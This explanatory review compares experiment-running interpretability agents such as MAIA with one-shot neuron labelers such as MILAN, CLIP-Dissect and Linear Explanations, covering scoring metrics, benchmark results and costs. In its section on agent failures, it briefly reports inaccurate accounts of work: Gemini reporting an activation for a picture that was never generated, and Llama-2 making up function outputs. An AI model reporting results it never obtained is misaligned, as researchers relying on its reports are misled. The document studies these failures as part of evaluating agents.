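# Scoring descriptions of neurons: experiment-running agents and one-shot labelers compared

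## How neurons are described and what a score measures

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer performs many small calculations, each of which produces its own number for every input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word "unit" for any part of a network that yields one number per input. A unit can be a single neuron or a channel in an image network, which is one filter applied across the whole picture. It can also be a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a layer's activity into many parts, few of which are active at once.

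A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Researchers usually study a unit through its exemplars, the inputs in a dataset that activate it most strongly. In an easy example from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), something inside a language model activates on the tokens (words or pieces of words) "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", so a suitable description is "city names". Many units are harder to describe. Some are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) attribute this to networks spreading a vast number of concepts over combinations of neurons.

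Interest in such descriptions comes partly from safety research. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* notes that a model's outputs may not reveal whether it uses biased rules of thumb or deceives, and proposes looking inside the model, starting with what each component does. People can do this by hand, but it is slow, and GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that is small by present standards, has 307,200 neurons in the layers OpenAI studied.

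Descriptions also have direct uses. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, searched the descriptions of units in image classifiers for words such as "face" and "nose", then checked the matches by eye. They found 213 face units across models trained on ordinary photographs, and 142 across models trained on the same photographs with the faces blurred. Blurring had therefore not stopped the models from forming face detectors. They also trained a classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner, and tested it on pictures with random class names in the corner. Its accuracy was 58.8%, and deleting 13 units whose descriptions mentioned text raised it by 4.9 points. Both uses depend on accurate descriptions, since the search would miss a face unit labeled "round objects".

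### Three one-shot labelers

A one-shot labeler describes a unit in a single pass, using activations already recorded. The earliest ones picked a name from a fixed list. Network Dissection, from 2017, needed a dataset in which people had labeled every pixel with its concepts, and could find only those concepts.

MILAN, the labeler of Hernandez and colleagues, writes free text instead. It starts from a unit's 15 strongest images, each with a mask that shows where in the picture the unit was most active. The task is to find a phrase that suits all 15 regions together. To teach a program this, the researchers took exemplars from about 20,000 units in seven vision networks and had three people per unit write down what the regions had in common, which gave 60,000 descriptions. On these they trained two models. A captioner estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would write description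 d on seeing the exemplar regions E. A language model that sees no images estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d about any unit at all. MILAN then looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information:

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The second term penalizes phrases that would suit almost anything. One of the paper's examples is a unit that activates on patches of grass near animals, but not on other grass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the captioner gives "animals" a probability of 0.02 and "grass near animals" 0.01, while the language model gives them 0.01 and 0.0001. A plain captioner would choose "animals". The mutual information is 0.7 for "animals" and 4.6 for "grass near animals", so scoring by mutual information selects "grass near animals" instead.

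At full strength, the penalty also pushes out ordinary words such as "the" and produces broken phrases. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply log p(d) by 0.2, and use the formula only to re-rank 50 candidates that the captioner already rates as likely. With the invented numbers, "grass near animals" still scores higher, at −2.8 against −3.0. MILAN's descriptions can be incomplete or wrong. For a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, it left out the cupcakes. For one that a person had described as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", it wrote "noodle dishes". Hernandez and colleagues call the descriptions partial and potentially noisy.

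Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, did away with the human annotations. Their method relies on CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, whose training gives a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. Comparing the two lists shows how well a text fits an image. The method has three steps:

1. CLIP rates every image in a probe dataset against every entry in a list of concepts, usually the 20,000 most common English words. The result is a table with a row for each image and a column for each word.
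2. The network under study processes the same images, and the program records the unit's activation on each, averaged over the picture.
3. The program finds the column that best matches the unit's activations. The word at the head of that column becomes the label.

The labels depend heavily on how the third step defines "best matches". Oikarinen and Weng compared several rules on the final layer of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Each unit in that layer stands for one class, so the right answer is known. With the 1,000 class names as the concept list, cosine similarity, which takes all the probe images into account, found the exact class for 15.9% of the units. A softened form of the mutual information that MILAN uses found it for 95%. Under this second rule, the probability that an image counts as an exemplar is 0.998 for the strongest image,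 falls to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero after that, so CLIP-Dissect records activations over a whole dataset but uses only 100 images to choose each label. Averaging over the picture also discards the location of the response, which makes simple local patterns harder to detect. A one-word label also cannot express a complicated function.

The best-known one-shot labeler for language models is OpenAI's GPT-4 explainer (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe how it works in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. GPT-2 XL processes 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each from its own training data, while a program records every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, the program picks the five excerpts with the highest activations on a single token. It lists each excerpt one token per line, with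 the activation beside it, and rescales the activations to run from 0 to 10, which Feldhus and Kopf note loses some precision. It then sends the lists to GPT-4 with a few worked examples, and GPT-4 replies with a short description.

The layout of those lists affected the quality of the descriptions, at least for weaker models. Lee and colleagues showed the model the plain text of each excerpt followed by the tokens that activated the neuron most, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. Five of the researchers then rated descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which layout had produced them. With GPT-3.5 as the writer, the average rating rose from 3.49 to 4.31. With GPT-4 it barely changed, from 4.37 to 4.40. Because the effect of layout depended on the model, differences between the models used can easily distort a comparison of two labeling methods.

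### How an agent works

MILAN bases its description of a unit on 15 images, CLIP-Dissect on 100, and the GPT-4 explainer on five text excerpts, all from among the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. The description is therefore a guess about every other input. OpenAI acknowledges that a description from its own method could score well and still fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only records a correlation. OpenAI partly addressed this by having GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples and then revise its description based on the neuron's activations on them, which raised scores.

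An agent makes that remedy its main procedure. The agent is a language or vision-language model that can run the network under study on inputs it chooses. It forms a hypothesis about the unit, usually after looking at some exemplars, and devises inputs to test it. It then reads the activations, revises the hypothesis and repeats the process. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* gives an example from MAIA, the agent at the center of this debate. MAIA considered facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible explanations for one unit's activations. A portrait of someone in a tie contains all three, so portraits alone may never show which one the unit responds to. MAIA edited a picture of a face to add a bow tie, and the unit's response increased.

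Agents differ in how much of the experimental loop their designers prescribe. *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses a version of MAIA to label visual concepts, leaves most of it to the model. The model is told to run small experiments, with one to three new images or edits at a time, to update its hypotheses after seeing the results, and to stop when confident. It must conclude after 25 rounds. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studies components that work together on a task inside a language model. In every round, it follows a fixed order, analyzing the last results, stating three to five plausible hypotheses, and then proposing the next experiments with a reason for each.

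*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) includes scoring in the agent's loop. For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the unit and 12 matched texts that should not. It runs all 24, computes seven measures of how well the hypothesis held up, and revises the hypothesis to improve the measures on which it did worst. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, such as five, or sooner if the leading hypothesis has settled and no new counterexamples appear. Such an agent has in effect optimized its description against a scoring method, which matters when someone later grades the description with a similar method.

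### Activations against concept labels

An agent and a one-shot labeler both give their final description as a phrase or a sentence, so the same scoring methods apply to both. The unit produces numbers rather than words, so nearly every method turns the description into numbers too. Oikarinen and colleagues show that the seemingly different scoring methods of 19 earlier studies share one form. For a set of test inputs, the activation vector, a, lists the unit's activation on each input. The concept vector, c, lists whether the described concept is present in each input: 1 for yes, 0 for no, or a fraction where the judges disagree. A score is a function s(a, c) that measures how well the two vectors agree.

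Studies differ in the function they choose and in where the concept labels come from. Some use a dataset's existing annotations, some pay people or use a model to judge each input, and others generate new inputs from the description and count those as positive. Studies also differ in what counts as one input, which can be a whole picture, a single pixel or a token.

Several common functions need yes-or-no activations, so the scorer first sets a cut-off and counts, say, the top 5% of inputs as active. Three measures then follow from simple counts:

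- Recall is the share of active inputs that fit the description.
- Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that are active.
- Intersection over union is the number of inputs that are active and also fit, divided by the number that are active, fit, or both.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate them with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit activates only on pets, so its activation vector is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. They compare four possible descriptions of the unit.

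| Description | Dog | Cat | Dog | Bear | Monkey | Flamingo | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets perfect recall because all three active pictures show animals, but its precision is only 0.5 because three of the six animals do not activate the unit. "Dog" gets perfect precision because both dogs activate the unit, but it misses the cat, so its recall is two thirds. "Pet" ties with "animal" on recall and with "cat" on precision, and only intersection over union scores it above all the other labels.

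The same two errors occur with text. EleutherAI, a research group that works on scoring such descriptions, gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, so it has high recall and low precision. "Stop after don't" is too narrow, so it has high precision and low recall. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) read a description as a claim that the neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that match it. Precision tests the "all" and recall tests the "only". Some papers swap the two terms because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept, rather than the concept as a predictor of the unit.

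Correlation needs no cut-off because it compares the raw activations with the concept labels. On the six pictures, the correlation is 1 for "pet", 0.71 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". It is undefined for "animal" because correlation requires labels that vary, and that label is the same for every picture.

Real units are much less tidy than the pet unit. Network Dissection measured intersection over union pixel by pixel and accepted a concept as a unit's label once the overlap passed 0.04. Real datasets are also far larger than six pictures, and someone has to fill in the concept vector. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having three people label a full dataset costs about $600 for one description of one unit. Labeling a small random sample is cheaper but often useless, because most concepts are rare and the sample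 may contain no examples. Most earlier crowdsourced studies avoided this problem by showing people a unit's exemplars and asking whether the description fitted them. That measures only recall, so "animal" would pass as a description of the pet unit even though it is too broad.

### What the dispute is about

The comparison between agents and one-shot labelers uses three kinds of score. In simulation scoring, a model or a person predicts the unit's activations from the description alone, and the score is the agreement between the predicted and real activations. A contrastive test collects or generates new inputs, some that fit the description and some that do not, and compares the unit's activations on the two groups. Agreement with human-written labels measures how close the description is in meaning to one a person wrote for the same unit. This last kind falls outside the two-vector form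 because it compares two texts and does not use the unit's activations.

Feldhus and Kopf count five families in the wider literature. One of their additions covers the unit's effect on the network's output, which a description of its inputs doesn't specify. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and "periods" would be an accurate description either way.

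MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, which presents the agent MAIA, argues that one-shot labelers are of limited use without experiments. It describes them as primarily tools for "one-shot hypothesis generation" that look at a limited set of inputs and often have low precision. On this view an agent should do better because it can test a broad guess like "animal" on a bear and discard the guess if the neuron does not respond. A large crowdsourced study by Oikarinen and colleagues, which used correlation as its measure, gives evidence against this view. In two vision models, the best descriptions overall came from Linear Explanations, a one-shot method that describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, and MAIA was among the methods it beat. Two of the researchers had invented Linear Explanations, and its weighted sums can express more than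 a single phrase can, so the result is not conclusive. But it raises the question of whether running experiments makes a description more accurate, or whether the agents' reported advantage comes from the scores their developers chose and the stronger models they run on.

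## The case for agents that run experiments

Supporters of agents argue that exemplars can only suggest hypotheses, and that choosing between them requires an experiment, such as when MAIA added a bow tie. MIT's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* therefore contrasts agents that form and test hypotheses with procedures that "passively classify or summarize examples".

Exemplars also come from a fixed dataset, which may not contain the inputs that matter most. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which adapts the approach to neurons in the monkey visual system, describes the same problem in neuroscience: traditional studies show a neuron a few hundred or a few thousand images and may miss the ones it responds to most strongly. Its agent instead uses a "digital twin", a model that predicts the neuron's responses, so it can screen millions of images.

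Supporters also value agents because they can take on a different question when someone changes their instructions, while a labeler can only produce labels. Researchers at MIT CSAIL asked their agent MAIA which pictures of labradors an image classifier was likely to get wrong, and MAIA identified the pictures of black labradors.

All this assumes that the agent thinks of the right experiments and reads the results correctly. The researchers who built MAIA had tested that assumption a year earlier on text and numbers.

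### FIND: functions with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of a unit in a real network, so we can't be sure that an agent has found it. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *FIND* by writing 2,275 small functions whose workings they knew. The agent can't see a function's code and can only choose inputs and read the outputs.

| Type of function | Number | Simple example | Harder example |
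|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | ax + b | the absolute value of x, but random values inside one interval |
| String | 1,000 | reverse the word: "apple" becomes "elppa" | reverse the word, then replace "a" with "b" |
| Entity | 200 | high output for words about plants | high output for words about plants or winter sports |
| Relation | 75 | country to capital | country to capital, but "undefined" for countries in South America |

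The entity functions are the ones most like a unit in a neural network. Each takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the word relates to a hidden concept. The number is the probability that a language model, Vicuna, answers yes when asked whether the word relates to the concept.

In one run the hidden concept was road transport. An agent built on GPT-4 first tested "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" scored high, at 0.98. It then tried other forms of transport. "Bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13, "airplane" 0.001 and "boat" 0.0004. After a few more tests, including motorcycles, helicopters and submarines, the agent concluded that the function responds to ground vehicles. Agents are meant to work this way, using an early result to form a broad idea and further experiments to narrow it.

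FIND scores the agents in two ways. For numeric and string functions, the agent writes a program g that should behave like the true function f. A numeric program passes if its error is small relative to the size of the true outputs, for x between −128 and 128:

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

A string program has to give exactly the right output on test inputs, of which there are ten per function.

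To score a description in words, a judge model reads the agent's description and picks which of three examples fits it. If the description is "maps countries to their capitals", the choices might be Germany → Berlin, Germany → Europe and ruby → red. Each function has ten such questions, and guessing would get a third of them right. The judge is a version of Vicuna trained for this task. Given the true descriptions, it chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Its scores for individual functions also agreed closely with those of human judges (rank correlations of about 0.9).

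The GPT-4 agent wrote a passing program for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions. Its descriptions of the same string functions scored 82% on the multiple-choice test, so the choice of test mattered more than most choices of method do. Overall, the best agent failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions.

Some of these failures came from misreading good data. One numeric function stays near 9.7 until x is about 4, drops steeply until x is about 8, and then stays near 0.7. The agent ran it on every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at x = 5 and 1.23 at x = 7, but it reported that the drop lay between −6 and 0. In other cases the agent did not test a wide enough range of inputs. It almost never discovered the exceptions in the relation functions, such as the missing capitals of South America. This hardly lowered scores on the multiple-choice test, because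 only two of the ten questions concerned the exception. Agents scored slightly higher on relations with an exception than on those without one.

Schwettmann and colleagues also compared running experiments to only reading exemplars. In one setting, the language model wrote its description from the function's outputs for ten fixed words, two related to the function and eight unrelated. They call this setting "MILAN", after the one-shot labeler, but the same language models write the descriptions in every setting. In another setting, the agent got the ten words and could then run its own experiments. The table gives the multiple-choice scores.

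| Model | Entities: experiments only | Entities: exemplars only | Entities: both | Relations: experiments only | Relations: exemplars only | Relations: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Agents without exemplars did badly on entities. Schwettmann and colleagues attribute this to the agents' narrow search, which tends to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". These words don't reveal that a function responds to arachnids or to *The New York Times*. Llama-2 often ran no experiments and made up the function's outputs.

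The comparison between "exemplars only" and "both" matters more here. Adding experiments raised GPT-4's score by 18 points on relations but did not raise it on entities. This weakens the case for agents, because the entity functions imitate single units, while the relation functions imitate more complex parts of a network. But the test may have been too easy to show a benefit. Its wrong answers come from randomly chosen other functions, so a rough idea of the topic is usually enough to pick the right one, and an agent that had narrowed "transport" down to "road transport" would often score no higher.

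### MAIA's tools

The FIND agent could handle only text and numbers. MAIA, which MIT CSAIL presented in 2024, works on image networks and begins with exemplars when it chooses to, which it often does. It runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V writes short Python programs that call a set of tools, a computer executes them, and the resulting activations and images go back to GPT-4V, which decides what to do next. MIT CSAIL gave it these tools:

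- One finds the unit's exemplars, the 15 images in a standard ImageNet test collection that activate it most, and darkens everything outside the regions where the unit was active.
- An image generator, Stable Diffusion, makes new pictures from written prompts.
- An image editor, InstructPix2Pix, changes one thing in a picture, for instance by putting an antelope's horns on a horse.
- A fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing of the hypotheses so far, describes what it sees in the active regions or what several images have in common.
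- A log keeps the results that MAIA wants to use in later experiments.

MAIA can use its image generator and editor to test explanations that exemplars alone cannot separate. If a unit's exemplars show bow ties, MAIA can request pictures of a bow tie on a pet and on a child, and check whether the unit's response depends on the wearer. The fresh copy of GPT-4V is meant to limit confirmation bias, since a model that has been given the bow tie hypothesis may report bow ties in an ambiguous picture. At the end, MAIA writes a longer description and a short label. If the unit seems to respond to several unrelated things, MAIA lists them all.

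### The predictive test

MIT CSAIL wanted to know whether MAIA's labels predict how a unit responds to images that nobody has shown it. For each unit, the researchers had up to three labels to compare: one from MAIA, one from MILAN and one from a human expert. The test is a contrastive test with four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads each label and writes 14 image prompts for it. Seven describe images that should activate the unit and seven describe neutral images. For the label "intricate masks", it might write "a Venetian mask" and "a red bus".
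2. The prompts for all three labels go into one pool of 42.
3. Another copy of GPT-4 goes through the pool once for each label. It picks the seven prompts that fit the label best and the seven that fit it least.
4. An image generator turns the prompts into pictures, and the researchers average the unit's activations on each group of seven. A good label has a high average for its best-fitting pictures and a low one for its worst-fitting pictures.

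Pooling is meant to catch incomplete labels. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for trains or dogs and 0 for anything else. One method labels it "dogs" and another "trains or dogs". If each label were scored only on its own prompts, "dogs" would get a perfect score, because all seven dog pictures would activate the unit and the buses and flowers would not. The pool also contains pictures of trains, which came from the fuller label. If two of them are among the seven pictures that fit "dogs" least, the neutral average for "dogs" rises from 0 to 2.9.

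This works only if at least one method's label includes trains. If all three labels are "dogs", the pool contains no trains and all three get perfect scores. Even if the pool contains trains, GPT-4 may pass over them, since a flower fits "dogs" no better than a train does. MIT CSAIL acknowledges that the test mainly distinguishes between labeling methods, and that it is informative only if the methods produce relevant prompts. The same label could therefore get a different score depending on which other methods are in the comparison.

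The test also closely resembles the way MAIA works. MAIA writes image prompts, examines the generated pictures and keeps the descriptions that predict the activations. MILAN uses only photographs, so if a unit reacts differently to generated pictures and real ones, only MAIA's descriptions can reflect that difference.

### Results on real units

MIT CSAIL ran the test on 100 units in each of three networks: ResNet-152, a classifier; DINO, trained on unlabeled images; and CLIP-RN50, the image encoder from a version of CLIP. The experts were eight interpretability researchers who knew Python. They had the same instructions and tools as MAIA, and they labeled a quarter of the units, with one expert per unit. They typically ran seven rounds of experiments per unit, but one difficult unit took 39.

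The pictures that best fit MAIA's labels activated the units more strongly than those that best fit MILAN's in all three networks, and MIT CSAIL concludes that MAIA is better than MILAN and often on par with the experts. The paper lists the average activations for positive and neutral pictures separately, and subtracting the neutral average from the positive one gives a single measure of how well a label separates the two groups. The paper's revised appendix also includes results for CLIP-Dissect.

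| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.57 | 2.23 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
| CLIP-RN50 | 1.05 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 1.40 |
| DINO | 1.35 | 0.64 | 2.15 | 3.30 |

Two figures in the DINO row differ from what the paper's printed averages would give. The paper prints a neutral average of 0.54 for MAIA, but that does not follow from the results for the separate layers. Weighting each layer by its number of units gives −0.22:

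(5 × 0.74 + 5 × 0.87 + 20 × 0.97 + 20 × 0.82 − 25 × 0.81 − 25 × 1.84) / 100 = −0.22

The same calculation reproduces MAIA's printed positive average of 1.93, so the 0.54 is probably a misprint. It would reduce MAIA's difference from 2.15 to 1.39, barely above MILAN's. The experts' printed averages for DINO, 1.97 and −0.23, do not match their layer scores either. With the same weights, the layer scores give averages of about 2.75 and −0.55, a difference of 3.30 instead of 2.20.

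MAIA beats MILAN in every network, but CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments and draws its labels from a fixed list, is slightly ahead of MAIA in two. MAIA is far ahead of CLIP-Dissect only in DINO, and nearly all of that lead comes from one of the six layers tested. When the activations are normalized, which keeps units with large activations from dominating the average, MAIA is just ahead of CLIP-Dissect. The evidence supports a tie between the two better than a win for either. It also fits the crowdsourced study by Oikarinen and colleagues, first published as *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), in which a one-shot method came first.

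MAIA's lead over MILAN also comes mostly from one layer in each network. In the first four layers tested in ResNet-152, the differences for MAIA and MILAN are within 0.1 of each other. In the last layer, MAIA's is 5.36 and MILAN's is 3.37, which accounts for nearly the whole lead. In each of the other two networks, a single layer accounts for about four fifths of the lead. This is partly because activations differ in size between layers. In some layers of ResNet-152 they are around 1, while in the last layer they reach 7 for pictures that fit, so an average of raw activations mostly reflects the last layer. But later layers also tend to have units that respond to recognizable objects, which are easier to name in a prompt and to draw. Experiments with generated pictures may be less useful for units that respond to edges and textures.

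MILAN is also a weak baseline, since its descriptions score near chance in another contrastive test. It is a captioner from 2022, while MAIA runs on GPT-4V, so MAIA's lead could come from the stronger model as easily as from the experiments.

The comparison with the experts is less favorable to MAIA than "on par" implies. The experts are ahead in ResNet-152 and DINO, and MAIA is ahead in CLIP-RN50. The experts labeled only a quarter of the units, so the averages do not cover the same ones. MIT CSAIL ran another experiment that avoids this problem and uses real photographs. People read a description of a unit and tried to pick the set of four images that strongly activated it from among three sets of random images, which guessing would do 25% of the time. Ten people did this for each of the same 25 units per network.

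| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| CLIP-RN50 | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| DINO | 48% | 67% | 81% |

In all three networks, the experts' descriptions helped people most, followed by MAIA's and then MILAN's. This is better evidence for MAIA's lead over MILAN than the predictive test, since it does not depend on generated pictures. It is also evidence that the experts got more out of the same tools than MAIA did. However, random images are easy to rule out, so a description that is much too broad, such as "animals" for a unit that responds only to dogs, would still lead people to the right set most of the time.

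### Synthetic neurons

A score on real units is only indirect evidence that a description is correct. MIT CSAIL therefore followed FIND's example and built 85 synthetic neurons, small programs that take an image and behave like a unit with a known description. Each one uses an object detector that looks for whatever a text names. The neuron's activation is the detector's confidence that the thing is there, and a second program marks where in the picture it is. There are three types:

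- Neurons for a single concept respond to one thing, such as stripes or a tail.
- Polysemantic neurons respond to either of two things, such as a truck or a train.
- Conditional neurons respond to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog when there is also a leash.

The concepts come from descriptions people wrote for MILAN's training data, so the test favored MILAN, if anything. MAIA, MILAN and the experts described the synthetic neurons the same way as real units. The experts again covered a quarter of the synthetic neurons.

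Crowdworkers then saw the true label with two descriptions and picked the description that matched it better. For a neuron that responds to tails, for example, they chose between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". Ten people judged each pair. They preferred MAIA to MILAN in 73% of trials, MAIA to the experts in 53%, and the experts to MILAN in 83%.

The 73% is a clear win, but the 53% is a tie. A quarter of the 85 neurons is about 21, and ten judges for each makes roughly 210 trials. With that few, chance alone can shift the result by about seven percentage points in either direction. The paper's stated margin of error, 0.1 points, is far too small. Judges also had to choose even when both descriptions were poor, so MAIA could beat MILAN on a neuron without describing it correctly.

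Synthetic neurons are also simpler than many real ones. The detector can find dogs and bridges, but it cannot imitate a unit that responds to edges or to the spokes-around-a-hub pattern that flowers and bicycle wheels share. The right descriptions of such units are the hardest to guess from exemplars, so experiments ought to help most with them, but tests on synthetic neurons cannot show whether they do.

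### Where MAIA goes wrong

The most serious mistake MIT CSAIL reports in MAIA is in testing hypotheses, which agents are supposed to be good at. MAIA sometimes looks for support for its hypothesis and stops when it finds some. In one case it generated an underwater picture that activated the unit more than any of the exemplars had. It then based an overly specific description on that picture, without checking whether other kinds of picture would activate the unit as strongly. A one-shot labeler cannot make this mistake, because it doesn't generate test pictures. MIT CSAIL says that people still need to steer MAIA to keep it from confirming its own guesses and drawing conclusions from small samples.

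The image tools cause other errors. The editor may fail to remove an object, remove the wrong one, or change too much of the picture. The generator handles negative instructions badly, and may draw a flag when asked for a flagpole without one. In either case, MAIA interprets the result as if the image matched its request. To reduce the problem, the researchers tell MAIA to phrase its edits as replacements, such as asking for a plain shirt in place of a bow tie rather than for the bow tie's removal. MAIA's scores improved in two of the three networks when it used DALL-E 3, a stronger image generator.

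The agent also needs a capable model. MIT CSAIL tried replacing GPT-4V with Gemini and with LLaVA, a free alternative. Both tended to describe the pictures instead of revising their hypotheses, and both copied example experiments from the instructions. Gemini once requested a picture of a dog on grass, then reported the activation for a nonexistent picture of a cat lying on grass. These models date from early 2024, and current ones are far stronger, so such basic failures may not predict how an agent built today would perform. However, a more capable model can still stop too early, after its first good guess.

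Later agents try to deal with that by making the checks compulsory. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) looks for the visual features that a whole image model relies on, such as a background the model has learned to associate with an object. After reaching a conclusion, the agent tests whether it accounts for the model's behavior and, if not, starts a new round of experiments. This self-checking clearly improved the results on 130 models built to rely on known features. Because the right answers were known, this is good evidence that checking helps an agent that already runs experiments. The test did not compare experimenting with one-shot labeling of single units.

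*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* compares one-shot descriptions with experimentally refined ones for sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma-2 language models. A single model writes a one-shot description from exemplars, then refines it in up to four rounds of experiments. For one feature, the one-shot description was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but the experiments showed that the feature responded to informal French. A refined description scored best for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

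These percentages are weak evidence that a typical refinement improves on the original description. Each comparison ranks one original description against as many as four refined ones, and refinement wins if any of them ranks first. If all five were equally good and the ranking were random, a refined description would win 80% of the time. If the four refinements were nearly identical, the figure would be closer to 50%. Most of the reported results fall between 50% and 80%. The ranking also uses the same seven measures that guided the refinements. The French example does show that an agent can correct a bad description, but the win rates don't show how often this happens.

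On a different task, explaining how the parts of a language model work together, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* found no consistent benefit from using an agent. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 14 tool calls per component but did about as well as the same model working in a single pass from a fixed set of experimental results.

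## The case for one-shot labelers

Most of the evidence for MAIA comes from its own developers. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego have since compared it with methods stronger than MILAN. The best one-shot labeler clearly beat MAIA, none of the other methods did clearly worse than MAIA, and all of them were cheaper.

CLIP-Dissect is much faster and cheaper than MAIA. On a single graphics card, CLIP-Dissect needs about five minutes to label all 2,048 units in the last block of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. MAIA needs about 255 hours, or seven and a half minutes per unit, and also requires a paid model. For 100 units, the UCSD group paid about $65 in ResNet-50 and $116 in ViT-B/16, an image classifier with the same basic design as a language model. Those sums include second attempts, because MAIA's first run gave no description for about 10 of the ResNet-50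 units and 20 of the ViT units. CLIP-Dissect always returns a word, and the word is always the same for the same images and word list.

### Linear Explanations

The one-shot labeler that did best, Linear Explanations, grew out of a criticism of exemplars, the images that activate a unit most. To measure how much of a unit's effect on the network comes from these images, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each unit in ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's predictions changed on 50,000 images. The top 15 images, the only ones MILAN uses, accounted for 0.26% of the average unit's total effect. The top 100, which CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for 1.5%. An image in the top 15 has roughly nine times the effect of an average image, but there are so many other images that even the top tenth accounted for only 31%.

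Weaker activations can also have a different cause. One ResNet-50 unit responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. A description based on its exemplars would leave out the animals.

Linear Explanations tries to predict the unit's activation on every image:

1. The program makes a table of concept labels, with a row for each image and a column for each concept. The labels can come from people or from SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, which estimates the probability that a concept is present.
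2. It records the unit's activation on each image.
3. It gives each concept a weight, choosing the weights so that the weighted sum of the labels comes close to the activations. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero.
4. It builds the description one concept at a time. At each step it tries the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and keeps the one that most improves the prediction. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another would add too little.

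If P(c | x) is the probability that image x contains concept c, and a(x) is the unit's activation, the last step chooses the weights w that minimize the squared error, summed over the images:

Σ [a(x) − w₁P(c₁ | x) − w₂P(c₂ | x) − …]²

For the snow unit, the description begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The method fits the weights on 70% of the images, tunes its settings on 10%, and tests on the other 20%.

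Linear Explanations runs no experiments. It differs from MILAN and CLIP-Dissect mainly in how many of the recorded activations it uses. The UCSD comparison limited it to one concept, so its weighted sums cannot explain why it did best.

### Estimating a correlation from 180 images

The comparison appears in *Beyond Top Activations*, a crowdsourced study by Oikarinen and colleagues. It scores a description by the correlation between the unit's activations and people's concept labels over a whole dataset, because exemplars alone can't show that a description is too broad. Labeling all 50,000 images in the dataset would have cost $600 per description, or $600,000 for the study's 1,000 descriptions, so the researchers had to estimate the correlations from a sample.

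The dataset has only 50 pictures of each ImageNet class, so 180 random images would include no picture of a given class about 84% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues instead used importance sampling, which picks the most informative images more often and then corrects for the uneven sampling. If the activations and the concept labels are each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is the average of their product over all images. An image affects the correlation most when both values are far from zero, so the ideal method would pick images in proportion to the absolute value of their product.

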